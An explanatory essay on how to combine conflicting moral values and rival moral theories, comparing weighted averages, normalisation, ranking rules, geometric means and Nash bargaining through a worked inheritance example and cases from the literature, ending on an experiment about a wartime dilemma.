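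Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reply that a person ought to do what is actually right, whatever she believes about morality. This may be correct about what makes an act right, but it doesn't help someone trying to find out which acts are right.

The woman can use this rule only if kin and equal concern are rival theories, at most one of which is true. If she is sure that she has duties to her relatives and that strangers matter too, 0.4 measures a value's importance, not how likely it is to be real.

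### Finding a common scale

Expected choiceworthiness needs a common unit just as much as the legacy table does. Utilitarianism implies that you should kill one person to save fifty, and a theory based on rights forbids it. It is hard to compare how wrong killing the one is under the rights theory with how wrong refusing to kill is under utilitarianism.

MacAskill and colleagues show that measuring two theories' values against a case they agree on can fail, because the exchange rate between the theories can depend on which case is chosen. Utilitarians add up welfare, while prioritarians give extra weight to people who have had less of it. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, and a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the benefit is 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If saving her matters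 equally on both theories, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the benefit is still 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. If saving the 64-year-old is what matters equally, one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

Another approach is to rescale every theory in the same way. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed normalising by range, which treats the gap between the best and worst options as equal for all theories. MacAskill and colleagues instead equalise the variance, so that every theory's scores are equally spread out. They reserve this for theories that have no common unit.

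They object to the range because it favours theories that put almost everything at one extreme or the other. Imagine that Sophie can save her family from a murderer by lying. She is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1 per cent sure of an absolutist theory on which every lie is about as wrong as anything can be. If the two ranges are equal, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must not lie. This would be true even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were a millionth of 1 per cent.

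They justify using the variance by arguing that a theory that scores all options equally can never affect a decision, so a theory's influence should depend on how far its scores are from being all equal. If we treat each theory's scores as a point in space, with one dimension per option, the distance to the nearest point where all scores are equal is proportional to the square root of the variance. By this measure, theories with equal variances have equal influence.

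On the woman's table, both methods put relatives first, the split second and strangers last, and doubling the unit of equal concern no longer changes the result. But the result now depends on which options are in the table. Suppose she adds a fourth option that she would never choose, spending the whole legacy on suing her relatives. She scores it −20 for kin, 1 for equal concern and 1 for custom. The −20 widens the range of kin scores so much that, after rescaling, the difference between her relatives getting everything and getting nothing becomes small. Both methods now put strangers first, the split second and relatives third.

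In *Vive la Différence?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney objects to variance normalisation on these grounds. Tarsney describes ten theories that all rank the same one of ten options worst. Five rate it very bad and the other five rate it abominable. After normalisation, the second five have almost no influence over the choice among the nine reasonable options, just because they rate the tenth lower than the other theories do.

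One solution would be to calculate the variance over every conceivable option, so that adding an option to the list changes nothing. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively lean against this because nobody could do the calculation. Tarsney adds that the variance may not exist for such a huge set. It seems better for the woman to compare specific improvements directly, as she did with the move from 1 to 10 on each scale, than to use a formula to derive her exchange rates from a list of options.

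### Rankings without numbers

Some moral views rank acts without giving them scores. On Kant's view, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second.

One can then treat the theories as voters. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a manager with three applicants for a job. A is a single mother with no other offers, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background. Jason divides his confidence between three views:

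| Confidence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent | A, B, C |
| 30 per cent | B, C, A |
| 40 per cent | C, A, B |

Under majority rule, A beats B with 70 per cent, B beats C with 60 per cent, and C beats A with 70 per cent, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The Borda rule avoids this by giving an option one point for each option ranked below it under a view, weighted by Jason's confidence in that view. C gets 110 points, A gets 100 and B gets 90, so Jason should hire C. But if A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40, even though the ranking of B and C under each view hasn't changed.

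The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options has some defect like this. No rule can always produce a transitive ranking, satisfy the Pareto condition, and rank any two options only by how the voters rank those two, unless it always follows a single voter. Majority voting can produce an intransitive ranking, the Borda rule lets a third option affect the order of two others, and always acting on one's favourite theory makes that theory the single voter the rule follows.

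A weighted average escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses information that rankings leave out: how much better one option is than another. Amartya Sen later showed that separate scores for each voter are not enough to escape it, and that the scores also need a common unit. The lawsuit could reverse the woman's ranking because normalisation had to construct this unit from the list of options, which made the ranking depend on that list.

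MacAskill and colleagues accept this defect in the Borda rule. They think rules based on majority contests have a worse one, because becoming more confident in a theory can lead to an option that the theory ranks lower. In one of their examples, a military commander's confidence in a strict theory rises from about 6 to 25 per cent, and a standard rule of this kind switches to a plan that the strict theory ranks lower.

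The Borda rule also ignores how far apart the options are. If the woman knew only how each value ranks her options, the split would be in the middle of every ranking, so it would get the same number of points whether it was almost as good as the best option or almost as bad as the worst.

A person may also partly believe theories that differ in form. One may give exact scores, another only a ranking, and a third may only divide acts into permissible and impermissible. Local custom, for example, might forbid giving everything to outsiders. Tarsney compares three ways of combining such theories. The first adds detail to the sparse theories, for instance by converting rankings into Borda points, but he thinks this amounts to making things up. The second removes detail from the richer theories until all of them only sort acts into permissible and impermissible, but then a trivial wrong counts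 as much as a terrible one. The third combines theories of the same form first and then combines the results. He tentatively prefers the third as the least bad, though it still requires adding or removing detail at the later stages.

### Judgement without a formula

W. D. Ross imagined a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for one person if kept, and 1,001 for somebody else if broken. He thought it clear that one extra unit of good doesn't justify breaking the promise. A weighted sum can give the same answer if it counts promise-keeping as a separate value worth more than one unit. But Ross denied that anyone could know in advance how much more, and he left the weighing of duties to judgement.

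A defender of the formula can answer that Ross may be using weights without knowing it. If a person's judgements meet Debreu's conditions, some sum will match all of them, even if she has never thought in numbers. We could work out her weights from her choices, then use them to detect inconsistencies and apply them to new cases.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that numbers don't belong in ethics. It doesn't show that the formula can replace judgement, because we had to get the weights from her judgements. Ross could also deny that his judgements meet the conditions, or that they ought to. A commenter on *Moral intuitions are surprisingly variable* similarly argues that when people disagree, some may object to adding up values, whatever the weights. A person therefore has to decide whether to add up values at all before she can use a weighted sum.

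### The additive fallacy

In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan gave a reason to doubt that moral judgements meet the conditions. He criticised the assumption that each morally relevant factor makes a separate contribution to the status of an act, and that this status is the sum of the contributions. Philosophers rely on this assumption when they compare two cases that differ in only one respect, find that the difference matters, and conclude that it must matter equally everywhere.

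Self-defence is a good illustration. Most people think it is worse to kill an innocent person than to let one die. But if an attacker is about to kill you and you can stop him in no other way, you may push him into a pit, and it seems no better merely to let him fall in. With invented scores, the four cases look like this:

| | Killing | Letting die |
|---|---|---|
| An innocent person | −100 | −40 |
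| An attacker who will otherwise kill you | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, killing is 60 points worse than letting die, while in the bottom row the two are equal. If the score were a sum of one number for who the person is and another for how he dies, the difference would be the same in both rows. Multiplication fits better. We could start with −100, multiply by 0.4 if the agent only lets the person die, and multiply by 0 if the person is an attacker.

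We can make the scores add up again by redefining the factors, for example by giving "killing an innocent person" and "letting an innocent person die" separate columns, scored −100 and −40. But ten factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, and if any of them might interact, we may need a separate judgement for each combination. We would then be using the sum only to record judgements we had already made. Adding is useful only if most factors don't interact, or if we can find a few simple rules for how they do.

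The woman should therefore check whether her own columns interact. Kin and custom do if her duty to relatives is stronger in a town where everybody relies on family. In that case, she can't give custom a weight without saying how well off her relatives are. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy expect interactions nearly everywhere.

### Weights that change with the option

A less drastic response is to keep the weighted average but let the weights depend on the circumstances. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) study weights that can also differ from one option to another. They show that a broad class of such methods, including expected choiceworthiness, can violate the weak Pareto condition, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too.

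A fixed set of weights cannot cause this problem, because an option that scores higher than another in every column must also have a higher weighted average. The problem can arise when each option has its own weights. In Szabo and Modgil's example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that may save many people later, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot uses two theories. Under one, it always calculates consequences. Under the other, it follows good rules where it has them and calculates only where it doesn't.

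| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Score from always calculating | 1 | 0 |
| Score from rules first | 4 | 3 |
| Weights before adjustment | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Weights after adjustment | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Weighted average after adjustment | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room. But the robot has little computing power, so its predictions are unreliable, and any score based on a prediction keeps only a tenth of its weight. For the left room, both scores depend on predictions, so their relative weights stay the same. For the right room, the second theory's score comes from a simple rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight. The second theory's score of 3 now counts for much more than the first theory's score of 0, so the robot goes right.

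Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a university has an easy department that admits 80 per cent of women and 75 per cent of men, and a hard one that admits 30 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men. If 100 women and 100 men apply, with 80 of the women choosing the hard department and 80 of the men the easy one, the university admits 40 women and 65 men. Women do better in both departments but worse overall, because their average is weighted towards the hard department and the men's towards the easy one.

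The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the robot chose well. One defence of its choice is that the left room scores higher on both theories because of the same shaky prediction, so their agreement is weak evidence. But the right room gained from the adjustment mainly because its worst score lost weight, which is an odd reason to prefer it. If a prediction is unreliable, it seems better to correct the score that depends on it and keep the weights unchanged. For example, if the woman doubts that her money would reach the strangers, she should lower their 10 for equal concern rather than decide that equal concern matters less when she is considering strangers.

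### Values that cannot be compared

Perhaps there is no exchange rate between some values. MacAskill and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could become an excellent clarinettist or an excellent philosopher, and neither career is better. The two don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the clarinettist would make that career better, but it may not. Still, being an outstanding clarinettist is clearly better than being a mediocre philosopher, so some comparisons are possible.

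A range of weights can represent this. One option is better than another only if it scores higher under every weight in the range. Suppose the woman keeps custom at 0.2 and knows only that the weight on kin is between 0.3 and 0.5, with equal concern getting the rest. Strangers score 5.7 and relatives 4.7 when the weight on kin is 0.3, but relatives score 6.5 and strangers 3.9 when it is 0.5, so neither option is better. If she could rule out weights on kin below 0.36, relatives would score higher throughout the range.

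This method doesn't favour splitting the difference, though people often do that when they can't compare two values. The split scores 5.0 whatever weight she gives to kin, and one of the other two options always scores at least 5.2. If she still feels that splitting is best, the most likely explanation is that low scores matter more to her than a plain weighted average allows.

A more extreme view is that nobody's welfare can ever be compared with anybody else's. Few people believe this, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that even a 0.01 per cent chance that it is true can stop a weighted average from ranking two options. Suppose someone can either save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. The extreme view sets no limit on how much the headache might count, so curing it wins under some of the permitted scores, and neither option is better overall. MacAskill and colleagues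 reply that we don't have to put these arbitrary scores on the same scale as utilitarianism's. If we normalise them first, the view has too little credibility for the headache to outweigh a hundred lives.

### The theory with the highest stakes

The same danger arises when a theory does give definite scores but they are enormous. MacAskill and colleagues call this fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He has 99 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, which gives the lie a score of 9.99, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If the absolutist theory scores the lie at minus infinity, the lie's expected score is also minus infinity, however small his confidence in that theory. A finite score worse than about −989 would also stop him from lying.

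The philosopher Jacob Ross suggests that we might either accept this result or hold that it is irrational to give such theories more than an infinitesimal probability. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. We can't simply accept the result, because Doug should also give some small probability to a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong, and the rule can't recommend either. Giving absolute prohibitions practically no chance of being right would be overconfident, because respected philosophers have defended them.

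Their main reply is that fanaticism also arises outside ethics. A tiny chance of an infinitely good afterlife causes the same trouble for ordinary decisions, and they expect that whatever solves one problem will solve the other. This reply is fair, but nobody has found a satisfactory solution yet.

They also question whether the absolutist theory's scores must be so large. Under that theory, avoiding a lie is infinitely more important than saving lives. Doug could take this to mean that lying matters enormously, or that lying matters a normal amount and saving lives hardly at all. On the second reading, a lie is equally bad under both theories, but much more is at stake under utilitarianism, so he should lie. They admit that the first reading seems more natural. The theory doesn't determine which reading is right, so Doug's decision depends on how he converts one scale into the other.

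A simpler precaution is to limit how high or low any score can go. The woman did this without noticing when she scored everything from 1 to 10. A value with a weight of 0.01 can then change the difference between two options by at most 0.09, so it can decide only a very close choice. But a limit hides real differences. If saving ten strangers already got the top score of 10, using the legacy to save a thousand would score no higher.

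## What changes when values are multiplied instead of added?

If the woman thinks that splitting the legacy is best, a weighted average of her scores won't agree with her, however she divides the weight between kin and equal concern. The weighted geometric mean, which uses the weights as powers, does:

Split = 5^0.4 × 5^0.4 × 5^0.2 = 5.0  
All to relatives = 10^0.4 × 1^0.4 × 6^0.2 = 3.6 (approximately)  
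All to distant strangers = 1^0.4 × 10^0.4 × 2^0.2 = 2.9 (approximately)

Her scores and weights are the same as before, but the split has moved from second place to first.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so ranking options by their geometric mean is the same as ranking them by the weighted average of their logarithms. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever a number doubles, so an improvement from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 5 to 10. If the woman gives everything to her relatives instead of splitting it, her score for kin doubles, but her score for equal concern falls to a fifth of what it was. The gain for custom, from 5 to 6, is far too small to make up the difference.

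The formula is therefore still a sum, but of transformed scores, like the sum of square roots that also ranked the split first. Like any such sum, it can't represent a trade-off between two values if that trade-off depends on the level of a third.

A score of zero on any value makes the whole product zero. An option with 10 for kin, 10 for custom and 0 for equal concern has a weighted average of 6, but its geometric mean is 0, which is worse than scoring 1 on everything. This may appeal to someone who thinks that no gain can excuse the complete neglect of a value. But the rule is crude, because an option that scores zero on one value ties with an option that scores zero on all of them, and a zero has the same effect whether the value's weight is 0.001 or 0.9.

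### Units and zero points

The table shows the geometric means after two changes to the woman's scores.

| Option | Original scores | Equal concern doubled | 10 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to relatives | 3.6 | 4.7 | 15.06 |
| Split | 5.0 | 6.6 | 15.00 |
| All to distant strangers | 2.9 | 3.8 | 14.22 |

Doubling the scores for equal concern multiplies all three results by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so their order stays the same, whereas the same change reversed the order under the weighted average. Adding 10 to every score, which doesn't change the order under the weighted average, now puts relatives just ahead of the split.

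This happens because adding 10 makes the low scores proportionally closer to the high ones. A score of 1 is a tenth of 10, but 11 is more than half of 20. If she adds 100, the options score about 105.5, 105.0 and 104.7, while their weighted averages are 105.6, 105.0 and 104.8. A logarithm is nearly a straight line far from zero, so multiplying gives almost the same results as adding.

A geometric mean needs a meaningful zero point for each value rather than a common unit. Money has an obvious zero, but duty to kin and equal concern don't. The woman has been scoring a value as 1 when the people it favours get none of the legacy, and she might decide that this should count as zero. If she subtracts 1 from every score, the split gets 4 and the other two options get 0. Or she might think that she still respects strangers when she gives them nothing, and that zero for equal concern should mean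 actively harming them. If this raises all her scores for equal concern by 10, relatives win with about 9.4 against 7.8 for the split. She would have to settle what counts as zero before she could use the formula to choose.

Negative scores are a worse problem, because a negative number raised to the power of 0.4 isn't an ordinary number. If two values have equal weight, we can avoid the powers and just multiply the scores, but then two losses make a positive product. An option that loses 3 on each value would score 9 and beat an option that gains 2 on each, which would score only 4. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains that before multiplying, we therefore have to exclude any option that takes a value below its zero point. If every option is a loss for some value, this excludes them all. We could then lower the zero points until all the scores were positive, but how far we lowered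 them could determine which option wins.

### The Human Development Index

In 2010 the United Nations switched from adding to multiplying in its Human Development Index. The index combines three scores between 0 and 1 for each country, covering life expectancy, schooling and income per person. It used to be the arithmetic mean of these scores, so a high income could make up for short lives at a fixed rate. It is now the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

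Zimbabwe's scores in the 2010 Human Development Index show how much multiplying instead of adding can change the result. It scored about 0.43 for life expectancy, 0.52 for schooling and 0.012 for income. The arithmetic mean of those scores is about 0.32, and the geometric mean is about 0.14. The income score was so low because Zimbabwe's income per person was $176 a year, and the index gave a score of zero to $163, the lowest income in its data.

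The economist Martin Ravallion worked out what trade-offs the new formula implied. In Zimbabwe, an extra year of life expectancy raised the index about as much as an extra 50 cents of annual income per person. In the richest countries, it raised the index as much as almost $9,000 would. The figure for Zimbabwe was so low because its income was close to the zero point, where even a few cents are a large proportional improvement. If its life expectancy had fallen from 47 to 42, about $3 more income per person would have kept its score the same.

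Multiplication isn't the only reason the index put such a low value on an extra year of life in Zimbabwe. The index scores income by its logarithm, so even with the arithmetic mean, the extra year would have been worth only about $18. The income level that scores zero also matters. If it had been $100, as the United Nations later set it, the extra year would have been worth about $3.70 under the geometric mean. Ravallion argued that a different formula could still have penalised uneven development without such troubling trade-offs.

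A defender could reasonably say that the index is a league table, which only describes countries and isn't a guide to what any government should maximise. The woman can't defend her formula this way, because she wants to use it to decide what to do.

### Uncertain moral weights

The geometric mean is also useful for averaging moral weights, which measure how much an animal's welfare counts compared with a human's. Suppose someone thinks a chicken is equally likely to count for as much as a human or for a hundredth as much. The arithmetic mean is 0.505, so two chickens count for slightly more than one human. But if she measures in chickens instead, a human is worth either 1 chicken or 100, and the mean is 50.5, so it takes about fifty chickens to equal one human. The geometric mean avoids this conflict because it gives the same ratio in both units, with a chicken worth 0.1 humans and a human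 worth 10 chickens.

Critics call the geometric mean unprincipled because it doesn't maximise expected value. If the value of a human's welfare is the same on both hypotheses, the expected value of helping five chickens equals that of helping about 2.5 humans, but the geometric mean puts it at 0.5. Even some supporters concede that the method has no principled basis, but they think it may work well in practice, as similar averages do in forecasting. The method also fails if chickens might not be conscious, because any chance of a zero weight makes the whole average zero.

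### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, makes a broader case for multiplying. He uses the term for a group of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric mean, often weighted by probability. One is Kelly betting, a rule for deciding how much to stake. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything on heads each time would maximise her expected wealth, but she would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. To maximise the geometric mean of her wealth, she should stake a fifth of it each time.

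Garrabrant also applies the idea to conflicting desires within one person. In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, an essay from the series, someone wants both to save the world and to play video games, with weights of two thirds and one third. An hour of work achieves 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good, depending on which of five situations she is in. The weighted geometric mean is highest if she works all the time in the three situations where work achieves most and plays all the time in the other two.

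Saving the world is astronomically more important than playing games, so a weighted sum that included its importance would leave her no time to play. In the geometric mean, that importance multiplies the score of every plan by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ranking. This gives some support to people who think they may keep part of their lives for themselves, but they have to justify the weight of one third in some other way. Garrabrant also worries that the calculation ignores how local some desires are. Someone whose work always achieves a lot would never play, and it may be little comfort that she would have played if things had been different.

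Multiplying values favours compromise even when compromise doesn't increase their total. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $100, and each values every dollar equally. If we maximise a weighted sum of their values, whoever has the larger weight gets everything, and with equal weights every division is equally good. If we maximise the weighted geometric mean, each gets a share equal to their weight, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Ann $60 and Bob $40. A small change in the weights then moves only a few dollars, while with a weighted sum it can move the whole $100 from one person to the other.

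The geometric mean also satisfies the Pareto condition when the options are certain and every score is positive, because an option that scores higher than another on every value has the higher product. Conversely, if people can divide or mix their options freely, any outcome that we can't improve for one party without making it worse for another is the best outcome under some set of weights. Dividing $100 into $80 and $20, for instance, is best with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this result doesn't determine the weights.

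Ignoring units can also mean ignoring useful information. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing tokens that are worth more to one of them than to the other. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each worth $1 to Alice and $10 to Bob. Maximizing the product of their gains gives them 50 tokens each, worth $50 to her and $500 to him. But if Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice $300, she gains $300 and he gains $700, so both do better. The first calculation left out this option because it considered only the tokens. Multiplication's ability to work without a common unit is an advantage only when no such unit exists, and money provides one once payments are possible.

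### Nash's solution to a bargain

The mathematician John Nash had already proposed a rule of this kind for bargaining in 1950. The disagreement point in his rule is what each party would get without a deal. Nash's solution is the deal with the highest Nash product, which is the parties' gains over that point multiplied together. With equal weights, this is the same as maximising the geometric mean of the gains.

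Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions, which Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, also discusses:

- No other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Measuring one party's gains in a different unit doesn't change the choice.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Removing deals that the parties didn't choose doesn't change the choice.

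To prove this, suppose the parties can also agree on lotteries between deals. Take the deal with the highest product, and choose units so that each party gains 1 from it. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a deal, and otherwise the original one, would have a product above 1. Now consider a larger set containing every pair of gains that add up to 2 or less. The parties' positions in this set are interchangeable, so they must gain equally, and by the first condition they gain 1 each. By the fourth condition, removing the extra deals doesn't change the choice, and by the second, neither does returning to the original units.

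Normalising violated the fourth condition when adding the option of a lawsuit reversed the order of the woman's other options. The geometric mean meets this condition if the zero points are fixed, because each option's mean then depends only on its own scores.

But the solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. If two people would each get nothing without a deal, they split $100 equally. If one of them would get $40 even without a deal, the product of their gains is highest when she takes $70 and the other takes $30. This may be a good prediction of what they would agree to, but it is fair only if she was entitled to the $40.

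### A parliament in one head

A negotiation among the woman's own values can't actually break down, so she has to decide what would happen if it did. The table shows the results of applying Nash's rule to her three options under different assumptions, with her weights as the powers.

| What happens without agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Each value gets its lowest score in the table | She splits the legacy |
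| Values draw lots for their favourite option, with chances equal to their weights | She keeps the lottery, with a 60 per cent chance for relatives |
| The law gives everything to her relatives | Her relatives keep everything |

In the second case, kin and custom both favour the relatives, so the expected scores without agreement are 6.4 for kin, 4.6 for equal concern and 4.4 for custom. The split would raise the scores for equal concern and custom but lower the score for kin, which would rule it out. In the third case, kin already has its top score, and any change would lower it. All three assumptions seem defensible, and the scores and weights are the same in each.

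With more than two parties, it is also unclear who would leave whom. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* raises the possibility of two parties continuing to cooperate without the third. Kin and custom could easily do this, and equal concern would then face them together.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied Nash's rule to moral uncertainty. Their approach treats rival moral theories as parties in a bargain, and a person's confidence in each theory determines its bargaining power. The method doesn't require comparing the theories' units, so a theory can't determine the result just by assigning enormous stakes to a choice.

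Multiplying values limits the influence of very large numbers, but a single zero makes the whole product zero. Doug, for example, can save ten lives by lying, and has 99 per cent confidence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory that forbids all lies. Suppose the worse option under each theory is worth zero, and Doug lies with probability p. The combined score is then proportional to p^0.99 × (1 − p)^0.01, which is highest when p is 0.99. This holds however bad a lie is under the second theory, as long as its score is finite. But if Doug has to choose one option for certain, both options score zero, because each is worth zero under one of the theories. His 1 per cent confidence in the second theory can then be enough to block the lie.

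Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the bargaining approach somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, but they tentatively concluded that the latter was better overall.

Because Nash's rule ignores units, it doesn't take into account which theory has more at stake in a single decision. Suppose two theories have equal weight. Prevailing is worth 9 to the first theory in one decision and 1 in another, and the values are reversed for the second theory. Applying the rule to each decision separately, with zero as the disagreement point, gives each theory an even chance of prevailing in each, so its expected gain is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. Applying the rule to both decisions together lets each theory prevail where it has more at stake and gain 9. A person's verdict can therefore depend on which decisions she considers together.

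Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's moral parliament allows such deals. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what she should do. If the woman treated her three intuitions as rival theories and her weights as her confidence in them, kin and equal concern would have 40 delegates each and custom would have 20. Under majority rule, the delegates for kin and custom could outvote those for equal concern whenever they agreed.

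Newberry and Ord therefore consider a voting system in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even a small party then has something to trade. The delegates for equal concern might give up their chance of winning the legacy in return for a tenth of the woman's salary every year. Nick Bostrom, who had earlier proposed a moral parliament, suggested that the delegates negotiate as if the vote were a lottery, even though the option with the most votes would always win. This protects minorities in the negotiation without leaving the final decision to chance.

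The parliament is a helpful way to think about conflicting views, but it isn't a complete method, because the woman still has to guess what her delegates would agree to. She could use Nash's rule to work it out, but then she would need a disagreement point again.

### One hat and two people

Suppose Ann and Bob want the same hat, and for each of them getting it is worth 1 and going without it is worth 0. If either of them gets the hat, the product of their gains is 1 × 0 = 0. If they toss a coin for it, each has an expected gain of 0.5, and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Nash's rule therefore ranks the toss above both of its possible results.

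Nash's rule breaks the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. According to the axiom, if two options are equally good, they remain equally good when we replace each with a lottery that has the same chance of giving some other outcome instead. Giving the hat to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good under Nash's rule. Now replace each option with a lottery that has a 50 per cent chance of giving the hat to Bob instead. The first becomes a coin toss between Ann and Bob, and the second still gives the hat to Bob. The two should still be equally good according to the axiom, but under Nash's rule the toss is better.

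Peitler makes the same objection about an arbitrator who has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. If she ranks lotteries by their expected score, as Harsanyi assumed, she can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

Peitler also proves that the problem isn't limited to ties at zero. Suppose two people can each gain anything from 0 to 1, but at least one of them must gain no more than 0.5. Without lotteries, the best deals give one person 1 and the other 0.5, for a product of 0.5. A coin toss between those two deals gives each person an expected gain of 0.75 and raises the product to about 0.56, so the original deals are no longer best. Peitler shows that this also happens with a rival rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

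Peitler and Schlag (2024) conclude in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that neither rule can come from a group preference that satisfies the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty.

### Is the coin toss fair or irrational?

One reply, which Diamond made about the heirloom, is that the toss is fairer. On this view, we should give up the independence axiom instead of fairness.

Peitler answers that people like the coin toss for reasons that don't conflict with the axiom. Ann may mind losing less if she had a chance, in which case a public toss has better results than simply giving the hat to Bob, so we should imagine a secret toss. The arbitrator may also toss a coin because she is indifferent and needs some way to choose, or because people suspect her of bias. None of these reasons requires her to think that a secret, impartial toss is better than both of its possible results.

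He adds that the American Arbitration Association reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of commercial disputes. This is weak evidence about the hat, because most disputes presumably have a stronger side, whereas Ann and Bob have equal claims. Someone may still think it is better for each to have had a real chance, even if neither ever finds out. Peitler's argument removes the practical reasons for a toss, but it doesn't refute this belief.

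The reply from fairness works less well for conflicts within one person, because the woman's sense of duty to her relatives can't feel slighted or benefit from having had a chance. She might owe a fair chance to her relatives and the strangers, who are people, but that is a reason to give fairness its own column.

Garrabrant accepts that his approach breaks the independence axiom, and defends this with the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob. Alice would like to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. If those are the only options, they will choose Boston, because Bob cares more. But they think Bob has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in California, which he would like much better than either city. They decide that if he doesn't get it, they will move to Atlanta, since the likely move to California already does so much for Bob.

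Some invented scores show how multiplying produces this choice. Suppose Alice gives Atlanta 3, Boston 2 and California 2, and Bob gives them 1, 4 and 10. Without California, Boston wins because its product is 2 × 4 = 8 and Atlanta's is 3 × 1 = 3. With an 80 per cent chance of California, the plan that falls back on Boston has expected scores of 2 for Alice and 8.8 for Bob, and a product of 17.6. The plan that falls back on Atlanta has expected scores of 2.2 and 8.2, and a product of about 18.0, so multiplying favours Atlanta as the fallback.

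A critic can argue that this could lose the couple money. Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and someone then offers to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they now compare only the two remaining cities, they will pay, although they could have planned on Boston for free. Garrabrant replies that they will refuse, because they still care about what would have happened if Bob had got the job.

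Philosophers call such a trap a money pump. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that a money-pump argument isn't a theorem, because it relies on substantive assumptions. Here the critic assumes that the couple will forget their earlier agreement and decide afresh. If they don't, they keep their penny, but Bob has to live in Atlanta to make up for a benefit he never received. Whether that is fair to him is a moral question, which the couple can't settle by showing that nobody can exploit them.

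Peitler would go back to adding. He sets each party's disagreement point to 0 and the best it could get from any available deal to 1, then chooses the deal with the highest total. He shows that under this rule a lottery between deals never beats the best single deal. If a score of 1 is the disagreement point for every value, a version with unequal weights puts the woman's relatives first, with 0.60 against about 0.52 for the split and 0.44 for strangers. But like normalising by range, the rule violates Nash's fourth condition. Peitler notes that adding the scores without rescaling them would satisfy the condition, but the result would then depend on the units again.

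The woman could also keep multiplying and avoid lotteries by changing the order of her calculations. Suppose she leaves out custom and gives kin and equal concern a weight of 0.5 each. A coin toss between giving everything to relatives and giving everything to strangers has an expected score of 5.5 on each value, so Nash's method, with zero as the disagreement point, ranks it above the split, 5.5 to 5. If she instead works out the geometric mean for each outcome first, both outcomes score about 3.2, so the toss also scores about 3.2 and the split wins. This method satisfies the independence axiom, and it makes more sense if she objects to one side actually ending up with nothing. But it violates the Pareto condition for lotteries, because she would choose the split even though the toss has a higher expected score on both values.

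## How do people combine conflicting values in practice?

A weighted average gives the woman's legacy to her relatives, while a geometric mean splits it. Philosophers and economists have mostly defended such formulas with examples and proofs. Psychologists have run experiments that might show which formula, if any, describes how people weigh conflicting values.

### A war with options in between

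Most experiments on moral dilemmas offer only two options, such as pushing a man off a bridge or not, so they can't show whether people would choose a compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) used a dilemma with intermediate options in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*.

Participants consider a war between two countries they don't belong to, one of which is certain to win. If that country fights only the enemy's army, 6 million soldiers will die, about half of them from each side. If it bombs the enemy's cities and kills 4 million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also combine the two, and each civilian it kills will save about 1.5 soldiers. Participants choose the combination of deaths that feels morally right.

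The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each answered 21 versions of the dilemma, with between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk and between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved for each civilian killed. They answered all 21 versions twice, under two different descriptions of the people involved. In one, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

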